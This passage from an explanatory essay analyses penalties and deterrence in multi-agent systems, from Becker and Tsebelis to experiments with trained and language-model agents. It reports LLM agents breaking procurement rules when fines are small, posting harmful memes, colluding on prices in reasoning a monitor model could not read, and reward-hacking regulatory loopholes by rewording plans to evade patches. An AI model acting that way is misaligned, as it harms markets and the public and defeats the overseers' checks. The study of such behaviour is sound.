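Peer enforcement can deter violations only if agents punish the right targets, and a punisher's self-interest only weakly ensures that. In the foraging game, an agent gained 15 points for hitting a marked agent and lost 20 for hitting an unmarked one. An agent that couldn't tell them apart would still gain points on average by hitting everyone if more than 57% were marked. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the larger reward, the threshold was 83%. The designer can raise it further by increasing the penalty for hitting the wrong target, but only if something in the environment reliably identifies those mistakes.

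The agents also need a shared standard. If half the fishers think the quota is 10 tons and half think it is 8, an agent that lands 9 may be fined for a catch that half of them accept. A common standard can improve results, as in the Classifier Norm Model, where agents did better than ordinary learners without punishing less. But agents can also share a poor standard, as they did with the blue berries.

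Ideally, punishers would also gain nothing by punishing. An agent that profits from each fine has a reason to prefer violations to compliance, and perhaps to file false reports or punish cooperators. Yet the experiments with trained agents all rewarded punishing: 15 points in the foraging game, 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a bonus in the Classifier Norm Model and a shaped reward in the boycott. When punishing left agents with a small net loss in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, enforcement never developed.

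Refunding exactly the 10 points that an agent loses by punishing might avoid both problems, but Dasgupta and Musolesi tried refunds of 7 and 12, not 10. An agent that neither gains nor loses points by punishing might or might not learn to do it, so it would probably need another motive, such as concern for the remaining fish. Whoever grants the refund must also check that the target broke the norm. This again requires a detector, but it would only have to judge the cases agents report, not find every violation itself.

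## Whether a bigger penalty means fewer violations

Becker's condition holds the chance of detection fixed, but a larger penalty can change that chance when another agent decides how often to check.

### When the inspector reacts to the fine

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this point against Becker's approach in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989). Someone planning for rain can rely on the forecast because the weather doesn't react to the plan, but a criminal can't treat the police the same way because they react to crime. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating another player as part of nature the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

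His alternative is the inspection game. An agent gains g by violating a rule and loses a fine F if an inspector checks at that moment. Each check costs the inspector c, and each catch is worth b to it. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Suppose g = 10, F = 40, c = 5 and b = 25. The agent would violate if the inspector never checked, which would make checking worthwhile, but would comply if the inspector always checked, so the inspector would do better to stop. In the only Nash equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomise.

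For the agent to be willing to randomise, violating must bring it nothing on average, so the inspection rate has to be g/F, or 0.25. For the inspector to be willing to randomise, the average value of a check must equal its cost, so the violation rate has to be c/b, or 0.2. The fine affects only the inspection rate:

| Change | Inspection rate (g/F) | Violation rate (c/b) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.20 |
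| Fine doubled to 80 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Gain doubled to 20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cost of a check halved to 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Value of a catch doubled to 50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

If the fine doubles and the inspector still checks a quarter of the time, a violation gains the agent 10 but loses it an average of 20 in fines, so the agent stops violating. The inspector then loses 5 on every check and finds nothing, so it checks less often until violating is worthwhile again. Tsebelis (1990) put the conclusion in the title of a later article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. On this account, a designer can reduce violations by reducing the inspector's loss per check or raising its reward for catching a violation.

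The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen replied in 1992 that the result depends on special assumptions, such as both sides choosing at the same time. If the inspector instead announces an inspection rate in advance and has to keep to it, any rate above 0.25 stops every violation when the fine is 40, and any rate above 0.125 does when the fine is 80. Doubling the fine therefore halves the cost of deterrence, from about 1.25 to 0.625 per opportunity to violate.

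But the inspector must also have a reason to prevent violations. An inspector rewarded only for catches would announce a rate just below 0.25, so that the agent always violates. It would then gain 20 on each check, or about 5 per opportunity, whereas with full deterrence it would lose 1.25 per opportunity. It prefers deterrence only if each violation also reduces its payoff by more than 6.25.

The paradox can arise when the inspectors are also learning, like the agents that enforce norms on one another, but not when the designer fixes the inspection rate in the simulation. The paradox also depends on who receives the fine. If the inspector keeps it, b equals F, and the violation rate becomes c/F. Doubling the fine from 40 to 80 then halves violations, from 12.5% to about 6%, though the inspector also gains more from each violation it finds.

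People don't follow the formula exactly. In 2009, the sociologist Heiko Rauhut found in a laboratory version of the game that heavier punishment led inspectors to check less, as Tsebelis predicted, but also reduced offending. *Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilds the game using findings mainly from British studies and concludes that severity may affect offending after all, but that heavier punishment is a less certain remedy than incentives for people who obey the law. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) defends deterrence using evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies spread through a population.

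The equilibrium therefore predicts the violation rate poorly. The predicted drop in inspections is easier to check, because a designer can log how often agents inspect.

In theory, a larger fine can increase violations when there is a third player. Spengler (2012) modelled a briber, an official who may return the favour, and an inspector. A larger fine on the briber reduces bribery, but officials reciprocate so much more often that completed corrupt deals become more common. A larger fine on the official leads to more bribes but fewer completed deals. In a later thesis, *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, Spengler (2014) traces such unusual results to equilibria in which the players randomise. The results are therefore open to the same doubts as Tsebelis's, but they suggest that whom a designer fines can matter more than how much.

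### Penalties that make cooperation too risky

Agents that are still learning may trigger a penalty while they are trying to cooperate. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this problem in their penalty game of 1998. Two agents each choose action A, B or C without communicating, and both receive the same reward:

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
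| Agent chooses A | 10 | 0 | k |
| Agent chooses B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent chooses C | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents receive a penalty k, a negative number, when one chooses A and the other C. They do best if both choose A or both choose C. An agent that chooses B never loses anything, but it gets at most 2.

Early in training, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random, so A earns (10 + k)/3 on average and B earns 2/3. If k is below −8, B earns more, and both agents start to learn it. The more often one agent chooses B, the better B becomes for the other, so they can settle on a reward of 2 when 10 was available.

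A larger penalty also makes it harder to recover. Suppose the partner prefers A and divides its other choices equally between B and C. With k = −8, an agent does better choosing A than B if the partner chooses A more than a third of the time. That threshold rises to about 52% with k = −20 and about 84% with k = −100. A partner that is still exploring may not choose A that often. In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, the learners reached a cooperative outcome less often as the penalty grew.

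This game penalizes a mismatch, but a norm penalty would have the same effect if attempts to cooperate could trigger it. For example, two boats that have to take opposite ends of a net may collide while learning which end to take, and a heavy fine for collisions could teach both to fish alone. Introducing the fine after the boats have learned to work together would probably do less harm, because they would seldom collide.

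### Fines that weaken a duty

In the penalty game, agents avoid whatever the penalty falls on. In a reversal, by contrast, a penalty makes the penalised behaviour more common. The best-known example comes from an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections there roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare.

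*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended one of five suppliers of printer toner. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged between $2,800 and $3,100. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, took longer to deliver and had worse reviews. Breaking the rule by choosing an uncertified supplier therefore saved at least $2,100 and usually nearer $2,400.

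The models' prompts described a state regulation in one of three wordings. One required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000, another mentioned the regulation without requiring anything, and the third added that following it was optional. Some prompts also described random audits and a fine for using an uncertified supplier.

When the wording required certified suppliers, a $2,400 fine cut compliance from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% in Gemma 4 31B. Compliance stayed at 100% in GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and fell by 4 to 21 percentage points in the other five models. Each rate comes from about 25 answers, so a single answer can account for a 4-point fall. The falls in Gemini and Gemma are far too large to come from one answer, and they also appeared when the researchers replaced "requires" with "mandates" or "must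 use".

Okamoto and colleagues write in their introduction that information about penalties reduces compliance substantially in every model they tested. Their detailed results contradict this. The claim comes closer to the truth for the wording that only mentioned the regulation, where compliance fell in nine models, stayed the same in two and rose in one. With the optional wording, the small fine raised compliance in ten of the twelve. The simple average over the twelve models shows how much the effect depended on the wording:

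| Wording | No fine | $2,400, audit unlikely | $4,800, audit possible | $7,200, audit likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Only mentioned | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

This pattern fits the day-care explanation. A small fine weakened compliance when the models had treated the rule as binding, but gave them a reason to follow it when they had been told it was optional.

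However, only the first row is a clean comparison, because its prompts with and without a fine differ only in the sentences about enforcement. In the other two rows, the prompts without a fine also say that the legal department wanted the assistant to be aware of the regulation, and the optional version mentions a general push towards certified suppliers. Leaving these remarks out of the prompts with a fine may explain part of the fall in compliance in the second row, but it can't easily explain the rise in the third, since removing encouragement to comply should have lowered compliance.

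Larger fines restored compliance. When the rule was a requirement, Gemini complied in 86% of cases with the medium fine and 100% with the large one, and Gemma in 96% and 100%. The researchers estimated the expected small, medium and large fines at about $480, $2,400 and $5,760, assuming that "unlikely but possible", "possible" and "likely" meant chances of 20%, 50% and 80%. From the small fine upwards, compliance rises roughly as Becker's condition predicts. But the condition does not explain why the models complied so often with no stated fine. An agent that weighed only costs would have bought the cheapest toner, as the models nearly always did when no regulation was mentioned.

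The fine and the stated chance of an audit always rose together, which leaves two explanations for the drop at $2,400. The models may have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule and stopped seeing compliance as a duty, or they may have relaxed because audits were unlikely. Another experiment in the paper gives the second explanation some support. Its prompt used the wording that mentioned only the regulation and no fine, and the employee who wanted the toner added that audits in the area "basically never happen". Compliance fell from 96% to 60% in Llama 4 Maverick, from 81% to 48% in Nemotron and from 77% to 25% in MiniMax, but did not fall in GPT-OSS or Qwen. The models may also have taken the remark as a hint about what the employee wanted. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the fine while keeping the chance of an audit fixed, and include a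 prompt with unlikely audits but no fine.

The researchers tested the price explanation more directly by changing what they called the payment. They used the medium fine and the wording that only mentioned the regulation. As the explanation predicts, Gemini complied more often when the word was "fine" (64% of cases) than when it was "charge" (28%). But contrary to the explanation, Gemini also complied more often with "surcharge" (60%), which sounds like a price, than with "penalty" (48%).

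Pressure from inside the company could cancel the effect of even the largest fine. When a manager had authorised the assistant to use any supplier, Gemini, Gemma and Grok never chose a certified one, whatever the fine. If they had been comparing costs, the large fine should have been enough to make them choose one. The threat of public disapproval worked better than many of the fines. Even with no fine, the models complied in 94% of cases on average when they read that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers.

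Okamoto and colleagues advise leaving the amounts of fines out of prompts for models such as Gemini and Gemma. This advice applies only to penalties stated in the prompt. A fishing agent that has learned only from r' has no sense of duty that a small fine could weaken, so this kind of reversal seems unlikely for it.

### A penalty that was large enough on paper

The purchasing assistants only read about a fine, whereas *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested what language-model agents do after incurring a penalty. Ten models competed over a series of rounds for points called karma, which they earned by posting memes about news events to online communities. Some memes were harmful, such as those that mocked a disability or presented invented claims about a public figure as fact. Each harmful meme had a 30% chance of being removed, and removal reduced the agent's karma.

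The agents chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a round with a removal, compared with 34.5% after a round without one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that removal does not deter harmful choices. Judging by these rates, it may even have the opposite effect.

But the comparison pools all ten models, and those that choose harmful memes more often also have more removals. Gemma 3 27B, for example, chose harmful memes in 92% of rounds and contributed more of the rounds after a removal than Qwen3-235B, which chose them in 22%. Based on the models' published rates, the pooled rates would have been about 50% after a removal and 45% after a clean round if each model had chosen harmful memes at its own average rate regardless of the previous round. The mix of models therefore seems to explain only about 5 of the 29 points.

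The rest may still be partly chance. The rates suggest that most agents played about 24 rounds, which would mean fewer than 50 removals in total. Some removals also had nothing to do with harm, because communities that ban memes removed harmless ones with a probability of 55%. Qwen3-235B had a meme removed in 17% of rounds, although its harmful memes alone should have led to removals in about 7%. Removing a harmless meme teaches an agent nothing about the danger of posting a harmful one.

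A supporter of deterrence would ask whether the penalty was simply too small. By the simulation's own scoring, it was not. Each meme has a base score b. In the community it suits best, it earns 6b if it stays up, while a harmful meme that the moderators remove loses 4b. On average, a harmful meme therefore earns

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b

which is half of what a funny meme with the same base score earns. The harmful memes tended to have higher base scores, but not high enough to make up the difference. In all 98 events, the best harmful meme had a lower expected value than the best funny one, and in 39 of them it would have been worse even with no risk of removal. In the tournament, nine of the ten agents would have earned more by replacing their harmful choices with their own average result for funny memes.

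The agents did not have this information, however. They knew that removal had a 30% chance and would lose them karma, but not how much. They also had to judge which memes were harmful and how popular each would be. Sakib and colleagues suggest that the models expected provocative memes to attract more votes than they did. If so, a penalty can be large enough for the actual gain g but too small for the gain an agent expects.

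The researchers also varied the chance of removal in single-agent runs. Raising it from 30% to 50% did not reduce harmful choices, which rose from 30.3% to 36.4% in the neutral condition and from 40.4% to 42.6% under pressure. The confidence intervals rule out a fall of more than about 3 percentage points. When the chance was lowered to 20%, four models under pressure chose harmful memes 8 to 17 points more often than at 30%. Without pressure, the same change moved their choices by no more than 3 points. These results fit a weak deterrent better than no deterrent.

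"Pressure" here means a high karma target and the threat of elimination from the simulation. Across the ten models, it raised harmful choices by an average of 15 percentage points. Sakib and colleagues then tested its parts separately on three models. Neither threatening language nor a higher target had a clear effect on its own. Adding a rule that eliminated agents for earning too little raised harmful choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when the rule was stated calmly. The elimination rule is also a penalty, but it punishes poor results instead of harm. It resembles the minimum income that the fisher needs to stay in the game, which leads it to break its quota.

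In the tournament, agents above and below the median score chose harmful memes almost equally often, in 37.2% and 37.8% of rounds. If the same mechanism explained the tournament, agents should have taken more risks after falling behind.

None of these models trained on the karma they received. A reinforcement learner in the same market would have an incentive to move towards funny memes, because those earn more on average. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a penalty can fail to correct a mistaken belief when models are only told about it than when they are trained on it.

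### Collusion among firms run by language models

Markets let us compare forbidding a violation with enforcing the ban. The penalty on Q-learning platforms reduced collusion when it was part of the reward they learned from. Language models can collude without any training in the market, so a regulator may have to influence them through prompts or through enforcement while they run.

Prompts alone seem to do little to stop violations. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports experiments in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, set prices for competing firms. The agents tended towards tacit collusion even when prompted not to collude. The experiments used a market in which firms compete on price because economic theory predicts more competition there than in markets where firms choose how much to produce.

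*Institutional AI* (2026) tested enforcement in a market where firms can collude by dividing products between them. It compared agents under no rules, agents whose prompt forbade collusion, and agents under rules that a separate system enforced during the run. The rules formed a public "governance graph", and the system kept a log that nobody could alter. Enforcement reduced market division compared with both other conditions.

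These results differ on whether rules can restrain such firms, but they do not contradict each other, because telling firms not to collude is different from penalizing them for it. They also come from different markets, each with its own measure of collusion. The success of enforcement does not show that a larger fine would reduce collusion further. *Institutional AI* compared whole systems of governance, so the improvement could come from the monitoring, the consequences or the clearer rules.

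The position paper gives a reason to doubt that larger fines would solve the problem outside a simulation. Its experiments steered the agents' reasoning towards either strong collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell which from the text. An inspector who reads the agents' reasoning may therefore miss most violations. An inspector who checks prices will catch more, but prices can also be high for innocent reasons, such as the structure of the market.

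If a price-based rule fined 30% of colluding firms and 25% of honest ones, the fine would have to be more than 20 times the gain from collusion to deter it. An honest firm would then lose more than five times that gain on average. Firms might leave the market rather than pay that.

The paper proposes testing the agents in representative situations before they make market decisions, and certifying only those that compete. It argues that real markets have features that make collusion easier, such as stable sets of competitors and predictable demand, in answer to the possible objection that simplified markets exaggerate collusion. Certification would avoid having to prove intent after the fact. But the test would itself be a detector, and it would catch only the collusion that occurs in the situations chosen for it.

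## Whether violations stop or move elsewhere

A penalty deters only the acts that its detector covers, just as a certification test catches only the collusion that occurs in its chosen situations. An agent that gives up a penalised act may do harm through another, such as emptying the river. Harm can also shift to other agents (one fleet stays in port and another takes its catch) or to another time (everyone keeps to the quota while an inspector is present and over-fishes afterwards).

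Here the penalised act has become rarer, and the detector measures this correctly, unlike in the misreporting example. A more accurate detector for that act therefore doesn't help. The designer has to measure total harm, from all acts and all agents over the whole period, and compare it with the harm without the penalty.

### A choice between two harmful acts

Suppose over-fishing the lake (act A) gains an agent 6 tons and does 5 units of harm. The agent could instead net young fish in the river (act B), which gains it only 4 tons but does 7 units of harm. It has time for one or the other. What matters to it is the gain minus the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty times the chance of detection:

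| Expected penalty on A | Expected penalty on B | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Agent's choice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | A | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | B | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | −4 | 4 | B | 7 |
| 10 | 3 | −4 | 1 | B | 7 |
| 10 | 5 | −4 | −1 | Neither | 0 |

Once the expected penalty on A exceeds 2 tons, the agent switches to B. Recorded violations fall to zero, but harm rises from 5 to 7. Raising the penalty on A further has no effect because the agent no longer does A. The agent complies only if the expected penalty is above 6 tons on A and above 4 tons on B.

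The violation log does contain a hint. By Becker's condition, over-fishing should stop when the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 6 tons, but here it stops at 2. If a violation disappears at a third of the calculated price, the agent may have found something else to do. (The designer may also have overestimated the gain.)

The multitask model of employee pay predicts a similar shift of effort towards whatever the employer doesn't measure. Neither model implies that all of the harm moves, because some agents may have no river nearby. Suppose 100 agents over-fish, for a total harm of 500, and a penalty stops all of them. If 40 switch to the river, where each does a harm of 7, total harm falls to 280, a reduction of 44%. If 80 switch, it rises to 560. The penalty reduces total harm only if fewer than 5/7 of the agents, or about 71%, switch. Evidence of some displacement therefore doesn't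 settle whether a penalty is worth having, which depends on how many agents switch and how harmful the new act is compared with the old one.

### Marginal deterrence

Penalizing both acts can still produce displacement if the penalty for the lesser act is too large relative to the penalty for the greater one. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that a heavy punishment for a small offence removes the incentive not to commit a large one. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal five thousand. Stigler called this incentive marginal deterrence.

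The economics blog Freakonomics traces this idea to Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which warns that punishing theft as severely as murder encourages thieves to kill their victims. More added that killing the victim also makes both crimes less likely to be detected, because a dead victim can't testify.

In the fishery, an agent that will commit one of the two violations prefers A as long as the expected penalty on A is less than 2 tons above the one on B. Stigler warned that doubling a sensible schedule of penalties can distort this kind of comparison. With expected penalties of 3 tons on A and 1.5 on B, the agent over-fishes the lake because it nets 3 tons from A and only 2.5 from B. If the designer doubles both penalties, the agent nets 0 from A and 1 from B, so it moves to the river. If the designer triples them, both acts bring a net loss and the agent complies. Harm goes from 5 to 7 to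 0 as the penalties rise, so someone who tried only the doubling would wrongly conclude that heavier penalties increase harm.

Setting expected penalties in proportion to harm avoids the problem. If each act's expected penalty is k times its harm, raising k can never move an agent to a more harmful act, because it raises the penalty most for the most harmful acts. Here the expected penalty would be 5k for A and 7k for B. The agent would keep choosing A until k passed 1.2, and then stop committing violations.

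But the designer would need to know the harm and the chance of detection for every act, including those nobody has thought of. The simple penalty λ·d isn't adjusted to each act, since it is the same no matter how far an agent exceeds its quota.

### Income moved between tax years

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes an early case of trained agents shifting an activity in time. Four agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for coins. The most skilled earned about 22 coins per house and the least skilled about 11. Each agent's reward rose with its coins and fell with the work it did. A fifth learner, the planner, set tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years. The simulation split the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's reward was total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

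The agents learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which reduced their tax. This works when the rate falls as income rises. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 50 coins and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 20 each year, 40 in total. If it earns 100 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 20 + 5 = 25.

If the rates are reversed, to 10% on the first 50 coins and 40% above that, the steady earner pays 10 coins and the alternating one pays 25. In a later paper also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) accordingly found no such gaming under a schedule based on US federal income tax, where rates rise with income.

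A tax is a shaped reward, as the 2020 paper describes it, but it differs from a norm penalty because earning income breaks no rule and no detector has to decide whether a violation occurred. The same arithmetic still applies to norm penalties. A flat fine for any month in which an agent exceeds its quota works like a falling tax rate. If the fine is 20 tons, an agent that goes 5 tons over in each of three months is fined 60 tons in total, while an agent that goes 15 tons over in a single month is fined only 20, so agents do better by saving up their violations for one month.

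The planner's taxes beat the alternatives even though agents gamed them. In the 2020 experiments, they scored 16% higher on the combined measure of income and equality than the next best schedule, which was based on a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the 2021 experiments, they beat that formula by 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. The planner could adjust to income shifting because it learned alongside the agents and because its reward depended on the whole economy rather than the tax it collected.

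The agents gamed the Saez schedule too, so these comparisons don't show that the gaming was harmless. We can infer little from the planner's lead about how much either schedule lost to gaming. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with agents that cannot shift their income.

In the 2021 paper, only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the bracket between 204 and 510 coins. When the planner raised the rate for that bracket, this agent bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less. A designer who looked only at each agent's response to its own tax rate would have missed this effect on the others. A standard regression of the agents' incomes on their own taxes gave a sensitivity of about 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues got the best results from the Saez formula when they set the sensitivity to about 3. They attribute much of the difference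 to interactions between agents.

### New loopholes after each patch

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, gave language models rules to get around in 72 simulated regulatory environments. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before known loopholes were closed, 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds.

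In each environment a language model reads the rules and a scoring table, then writes a plan. On social media, for example, it gains 1 point per 1,000 views and loses 10 if the platform removes its content and 100 if the platform suspends its account. A second model translates the plan into actions from a hidden list, works out the consequences by fixed rules and calculates the score. The first model then trains on a reward that rises with the score, without being told to look for loopholes.

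After each round, the system writes a rule against every successful loophole, called a patch, and adds it to the prompt. Plans that break a patch earn no reward, so the penalty is applied through training, although the model also reads the rule in its prompt.

A judge model scored each strategy on whether it exploited the same weakness that a real amendment had later closed. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases. For the historical regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes on average, and 91% of its strategies matched a known loophole. Four other models trained the same way rediscovered between 46% and 52%.

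Training accounts for less of the result than the paper's title suggests. The same model without training found 54% of the historical loopholes when the researchers sampled the same number of plans from it. In the invented worlds, the untrained model did better than the trained one, at 61% to 52%. Many of the historical loopholes are well documented, so the model may have remembered some of them. For example, one airline plan recommends "hidden city" ticketing by name, in which a traveller books a longer journey because it is cheaper and gets off at the stopover.

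Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the historical environments. Scores mostly peaked early, but new loopholes kept appearing after the patches, from 12 under the US basketball league's salary cap to 65 in airline ticketing. Some later plans exploited a different weakness, which is displacement. Others kept the old mechanism and changed the wording to satisfy the patch, which is evasion. The researchers attribute evasion to patches that target the visible result instead of the mechanism behind it.

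In the simulation of US rules on generic drugs, closing one loophole led to the use of another. The first patch stopped brand-name firms from repeatedly delaying the same competitor by 30 months, as Congress did in 2003. The next patches limited payments to competitors for staying out of the market, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Later patches restricted practices such as "product hopping", in which a firm moves patients to a slightly altered drug. Bills against product hopping were still before Congress in 2026. The pursuit of reward determined the order of the simulated patches, so the match with the real reforms may be partly luck.

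The patches may have worked better than the growing list of loopholes suggests. In the last of the 100 rounds, no plans passed in four of the five environments, and 17% passed in the fifth. By then the patches may have blocked almost everything the model could do, harmful or not.

Liu and colleagues multiplied all the negative amounts in the historical scoring tables by factors from 0 to 20. Higher factors delayed the first successful loophole but left the share of loopholes rediscovered almost unchanged. That fits the two-act model, since a plan that never leads to a suspended account loses nothing, however large the penalty for suspension. But a loophole counts as rediscovered even if only one plan used it, so larger penalties could have made loophole use much rarer without changing the share.

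The study also can't show whether patches reduced harm. Its scores measure what the agent gains, and Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of economic damage. The study comes closest to measuring harm with a judge model's severity ratings, which run from 1 to 4 and averaged 1.9 for the trained model's historical loopholes. That average covers all rounds, so it doesn't show whether the loopholes that followed a patch were worse than those the patch closed.

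### Drivers who nominate someone else

A heavier penalty for speeding deterred some violations by human drivers and shifted the blame for other violations. *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026) studies speeding in Queensland, Australia, which raised its fines in July 2022. The fine for driving 11 or 12 km/h over the limit rose from 183 to 431 Australian dollars, and the demerit points rose from 1 to 3. A driver who collects 12 points in three years can lose their licence. In the other speed bands, only the fines rose.

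When a camera catches a car, the registered owner receives the penalty but can nominate somebody else as the driver. A false nomination is a crime, but it is hard to disprove if the photograph shows the car from behind. Fixed cameras photograph the front, but mobile cameras may photograph the back.

The researchers compared offences in the 150 days before and after the change. Among drivers caught by mobile cameras at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, nominations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, or 30% to 60% of the earlier rate. They did not clearly rise in the other speed bands or on fixed cameras. This pattern suggests that owners were avoiding the points. The immediate jump in July 2022 is not statistically significant (p = 0.112). The better evidence is that nominations kept rising over the following months, including relative to drivers caught at 9 or 10 km/h over.

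The data don't show which nominations were false. An owner who used to take one point for a son or daughter might name the real driver once the offence carries three points, so some of the increase may come from more accurate reporting.

An untruthful nomination, in which a speeding driver names someone else as the driver, is closer to evasion than to displacement across agents, because it moves the penalty but not the speeding. It looks like displacement because one driver's record improves and another's gets worse. Landing a catch under a neighbour's name is a similar kind of evasion.

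Each further penalty point matters more to a driver who already has ten than to one who has none, so a household gains by spreading points across its members. A tax with rising rates creates the same incentive. If the rate is 10% on the first 50 coins and 40% above that, one person who earns 100 pays 25, while two people who each earn 50 pay 10 in total. Rising penalties discourage an agent from bunching its violations in one period, but they reward spreading violations over several identities. A designer who fines repeat offenders more heavily should check whether an agent can act through copies of itself or redeploy with a clean record.

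Reoffending also fell among drivers whom fixed cameras caught at 11 or 12 km/h over the limit. The share caught speeding again within a year dropped by 4.6 percentage points, from 34.8% before the change. In the other bands, the estimated fall was 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Gauriot and Wisniewska conclude that higher fines alone did little. The comparison is imperfect because the fine also rose by more at 11 and 12 km/h over the limit than in the bands just above and below.

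Some speeding may also have moved to other roads. Mobile cameras issued fewer fines after the change, but the researchers could not tell whether drivers had slowed down, drivers had used apps to locate the cameras, or the authorities had used the cameras differently. The study counts detected offences, not crashes, so it doesn't measure total harm.

### Partial displacement and the missing measurements

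Queensland fits partial displacement much better than full displacement. Even if every additional nomination was false, the change altered who received the penalty in at most about one offence in a hundred, while reoffending fell by more than four drivers in a hundred. (The two figures come from different cameras, so one can't simply subtract them.)

Trained agents might shift to other violations more than human drivers do. In a survey a year after the change, two-thirds of Queensland drivers could not correctly identify the new lowest speeding bracket, and few people receive enough fines to learn by trial and error. A reinforcement learner could try the equivalent of a nomination thousands of times. Loopholes also kept appearing in the regulatory simulations, which is consistent with more shifting but shows only that alternatives existed and that the model found them.

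Whether displacement cancels the benefit of a trained penalty depends on total harm. Four of the seven experiments below measured an outcome that would include harm from unpenalised acts, and three did not:

| Experiment with trained agents | Main outcome measured | Would include harm from unpenalised acts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, Zheng and colleagues | Income and equality of the whole economy | Yes |
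| Fines between agents, Tang and colleagues | Reward of the whole group | Yes |
| Taboo berries, Koster and colleagues | Reward of the whole group, time spent poisoned | Yes |
| Boycott, Sun and colleagues | Apples collected by each agent | Yes |
| Hidden norms, Li and colleagues | Violations and completed tasks | No |
| Pac-Man, Neufeld and colleagues | Violations, score and games won | No |
| Regulations, Liu and colleagues | Loopholes found and the agent's own score | No |

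In a closed game, the group's total reward includes every harm one agent can do to another, so the total would fall if a penalty shifted agents to other acts that left the group worse off. But the games where penalties worked offered few alternatives to the penalised act. In the Coin Game, an agent can hurt its partner only by taking the partner's coins, which the fine already covers. The good results there are evidence that agents stop a penalised act when they have no other harmful act to turn to. The regulatory simulations gave the model many alternatives but did not measure harm. The tax experiments gave agents a choice of responses and measured the total outcome, but they had no norm that an agent could break.

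## Whether agents turn enforcement against those who comply

An agent can abuse enforcement even when nobody breaks the norm. For example, a fisher gains from getting a neighbour removed from the lake, whether or not the accusation against the neighbour is true.

### Tagging rivals to keep them away

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), trained agents can remove one another from a game that has no norm. The agents collect apples on a grid. The more apples remain within two squares of an empty spot, the faster a new one grows there. If none remain, nothing grows back until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent can fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps. The hit itself doesn't change either agent's reward.

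Each agent learned separately through Q-learning. In roughly the first 900 episodes, they found no use for the beam and learned not to fire it. They also became better at finding apples, and soon stripped the map so fast that they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes, they began to tag one another with the beam, at first when apples were scarce and later when apples were plentiful. The total harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level, and the apples lasted through the whole episode. Without the beam, agents often used up the apples before the episode ended.

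The beam helped because it reduced the number of agents collecting at any one time. If each of twelve agents spent a quarter of its time out of the game, for example, only nine would be collecting apples on average. An agent that left apples to regrow was as good a target as a greedy one, whereas in the experiments with silly rules and the Classifier Norm Model, agents lost points for punishing the wrong target. The agents with the beam had mostly learned to get rid of competitors, but a designer who looked only at the harvest and the number of tags might conclude that punishment had taught them restraint.

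In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than the other agents, who exhausted the rest of the map. When every agent could tag, inequality was highest on maps whose walled regions had a single entrance. The first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time, and on a map with one especially productive region the others never caught up. On maps with several entrances or no walls, the first agent to learn had no such advantage.

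Late in training, an agent did better by tagging than by not tagging, no matter how many others tagged, so in equilibrium everyone tags. But the average reward would have been highest if seven of the agents had not tagged, so the power to punish had created a new social dilemma.

### Payments that stop once they have worked

Agents could also reward one another for complying instead of punishing violations. In *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Chelărescu (2021) found that agents can abuse these rewards too. The agents used Learning to Incentivize Others, a method in which an agent can give away part of its own reward and learns how doing so will change the recipient's policy.

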